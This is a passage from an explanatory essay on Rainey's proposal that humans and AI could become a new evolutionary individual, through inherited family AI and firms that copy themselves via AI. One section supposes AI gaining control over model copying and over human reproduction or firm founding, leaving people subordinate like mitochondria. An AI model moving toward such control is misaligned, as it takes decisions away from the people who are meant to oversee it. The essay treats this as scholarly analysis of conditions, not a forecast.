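Separate AI lineages would have their own evolutionary interests, so a lasting partnership with people would need something to limit conflict, such as policing or partner choice. Inherited AI is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. In Rainey's version, each child receives a device with a copy of the parents' AI, including what it learnt from them. A rule that every family follows is enough to make the combination of person and AI heritable, even if the AI is not encoded in human genes. Rainey suggests that inheritance from one parent might work best,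 as with mitochondria.

Rainey argues that AI differs from a hammer, which families also pass on, because AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so each partner can keep changing the other. He expects selection on these human-AI pairs to quickly make people dependent on their AI.

Human generations are long, so rapid evolutionary change is unlikely. Suppose that families with one version of the AI have 2.2 children on average, those with another have 2, and every child inherits the family's version. The more successful version would rise from 50 to 72 per cent of families in ten generations, or about 250 years. The AI could change hundreds of times in each generation, which is the problem that long-lived hosts have with their microbes. Suppose also that the AI is updated monthly for 25 years and that the versions in a family have a relatedness of 0.5. Under the rough condition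 for host selection, a version that lost 0.1 per cent to its rivals at each update would have to raise the number of children by 30 per cent for host selection to favour it. People might well become dependent on AI much sooner, but through habit or law rather than natural selection.

### Firms that reproduce through their AI

Firms could change faster than families. They vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the firms that produced the most successful offspring.

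For example, a delivery company might have an AI system that plans routes, sets prices and hires staff. If a change to its hiring rules made new branches more likely to survive, the change would spread as those branches founded others. Franchises already copy manuals and brands in this way, but AI could also pass on details that no manual includes. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep the people who follow the AI's routines.

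A daughter firm would recruit its people from outside instead of inheriting them from its parent, and they could leave and have children elsewhere. This would make them more like the bacteria of a bobtail squid than like mitochondria. A lineage of such firms could be an evolutionary individual without combining human and AI reproduction. Its AI would carry most of what daughter firms inherited, even if people still owned the firms and made the copies.

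### Who would control the whole

In 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg considered in *PNAS* whether growing interdependence could turn people and AI into an integrated individual. They imagined AI as the centre that coordinates information and behaviour, while people provide bodies, energy and reproduction. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises the idea. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI.

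Rainey (2026) warns that the partner that begins a transition need not end up in control. Although people created AI, they could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria did. Mitochondria show that partners can become very unequal, but how their association with the host cell began is still disputed, so they are not evidence that the partner that started it lost control.

Control over copying probably matters more than which partner came first. The nucleus has that control over mitochondria. At present, people make the chips, run the data centres and decide which models to copy. If AI took over those decisions, and also influenced who had children or could found a firm, Rainey's warning would become much more realistic. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out conditions for a transition, not predicting one.

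### What human–AI pairs lack

Pairings of a person and an AI system already differ, and some of those differences could affect how many children the person has. But very little of the pairing passes to the next generation. Children may get a parent's old phone or share a subscription, but they usually build their own history with an AI system. A company can also replace the model on millions of accounts at once, which removes many of the differences that families might otherwise pass on.

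The dependence is also one-sided, because AI needs people to maintain it but people can live and have children without AI. The partnership also involves a third party, the company that runs the AI, which may profit from more use whether or not this helps users or their children. Vertical transmission alone would therefore not align everyone's interests.

Reproducing as a pair would not make a person and an AI a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks, as a separate question, what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to be a cognitive individual. A person and an AI system could pursue a goal together for years without having joint offspring, and a family could inherit the same AI for generations and still disagree with it about what to do.
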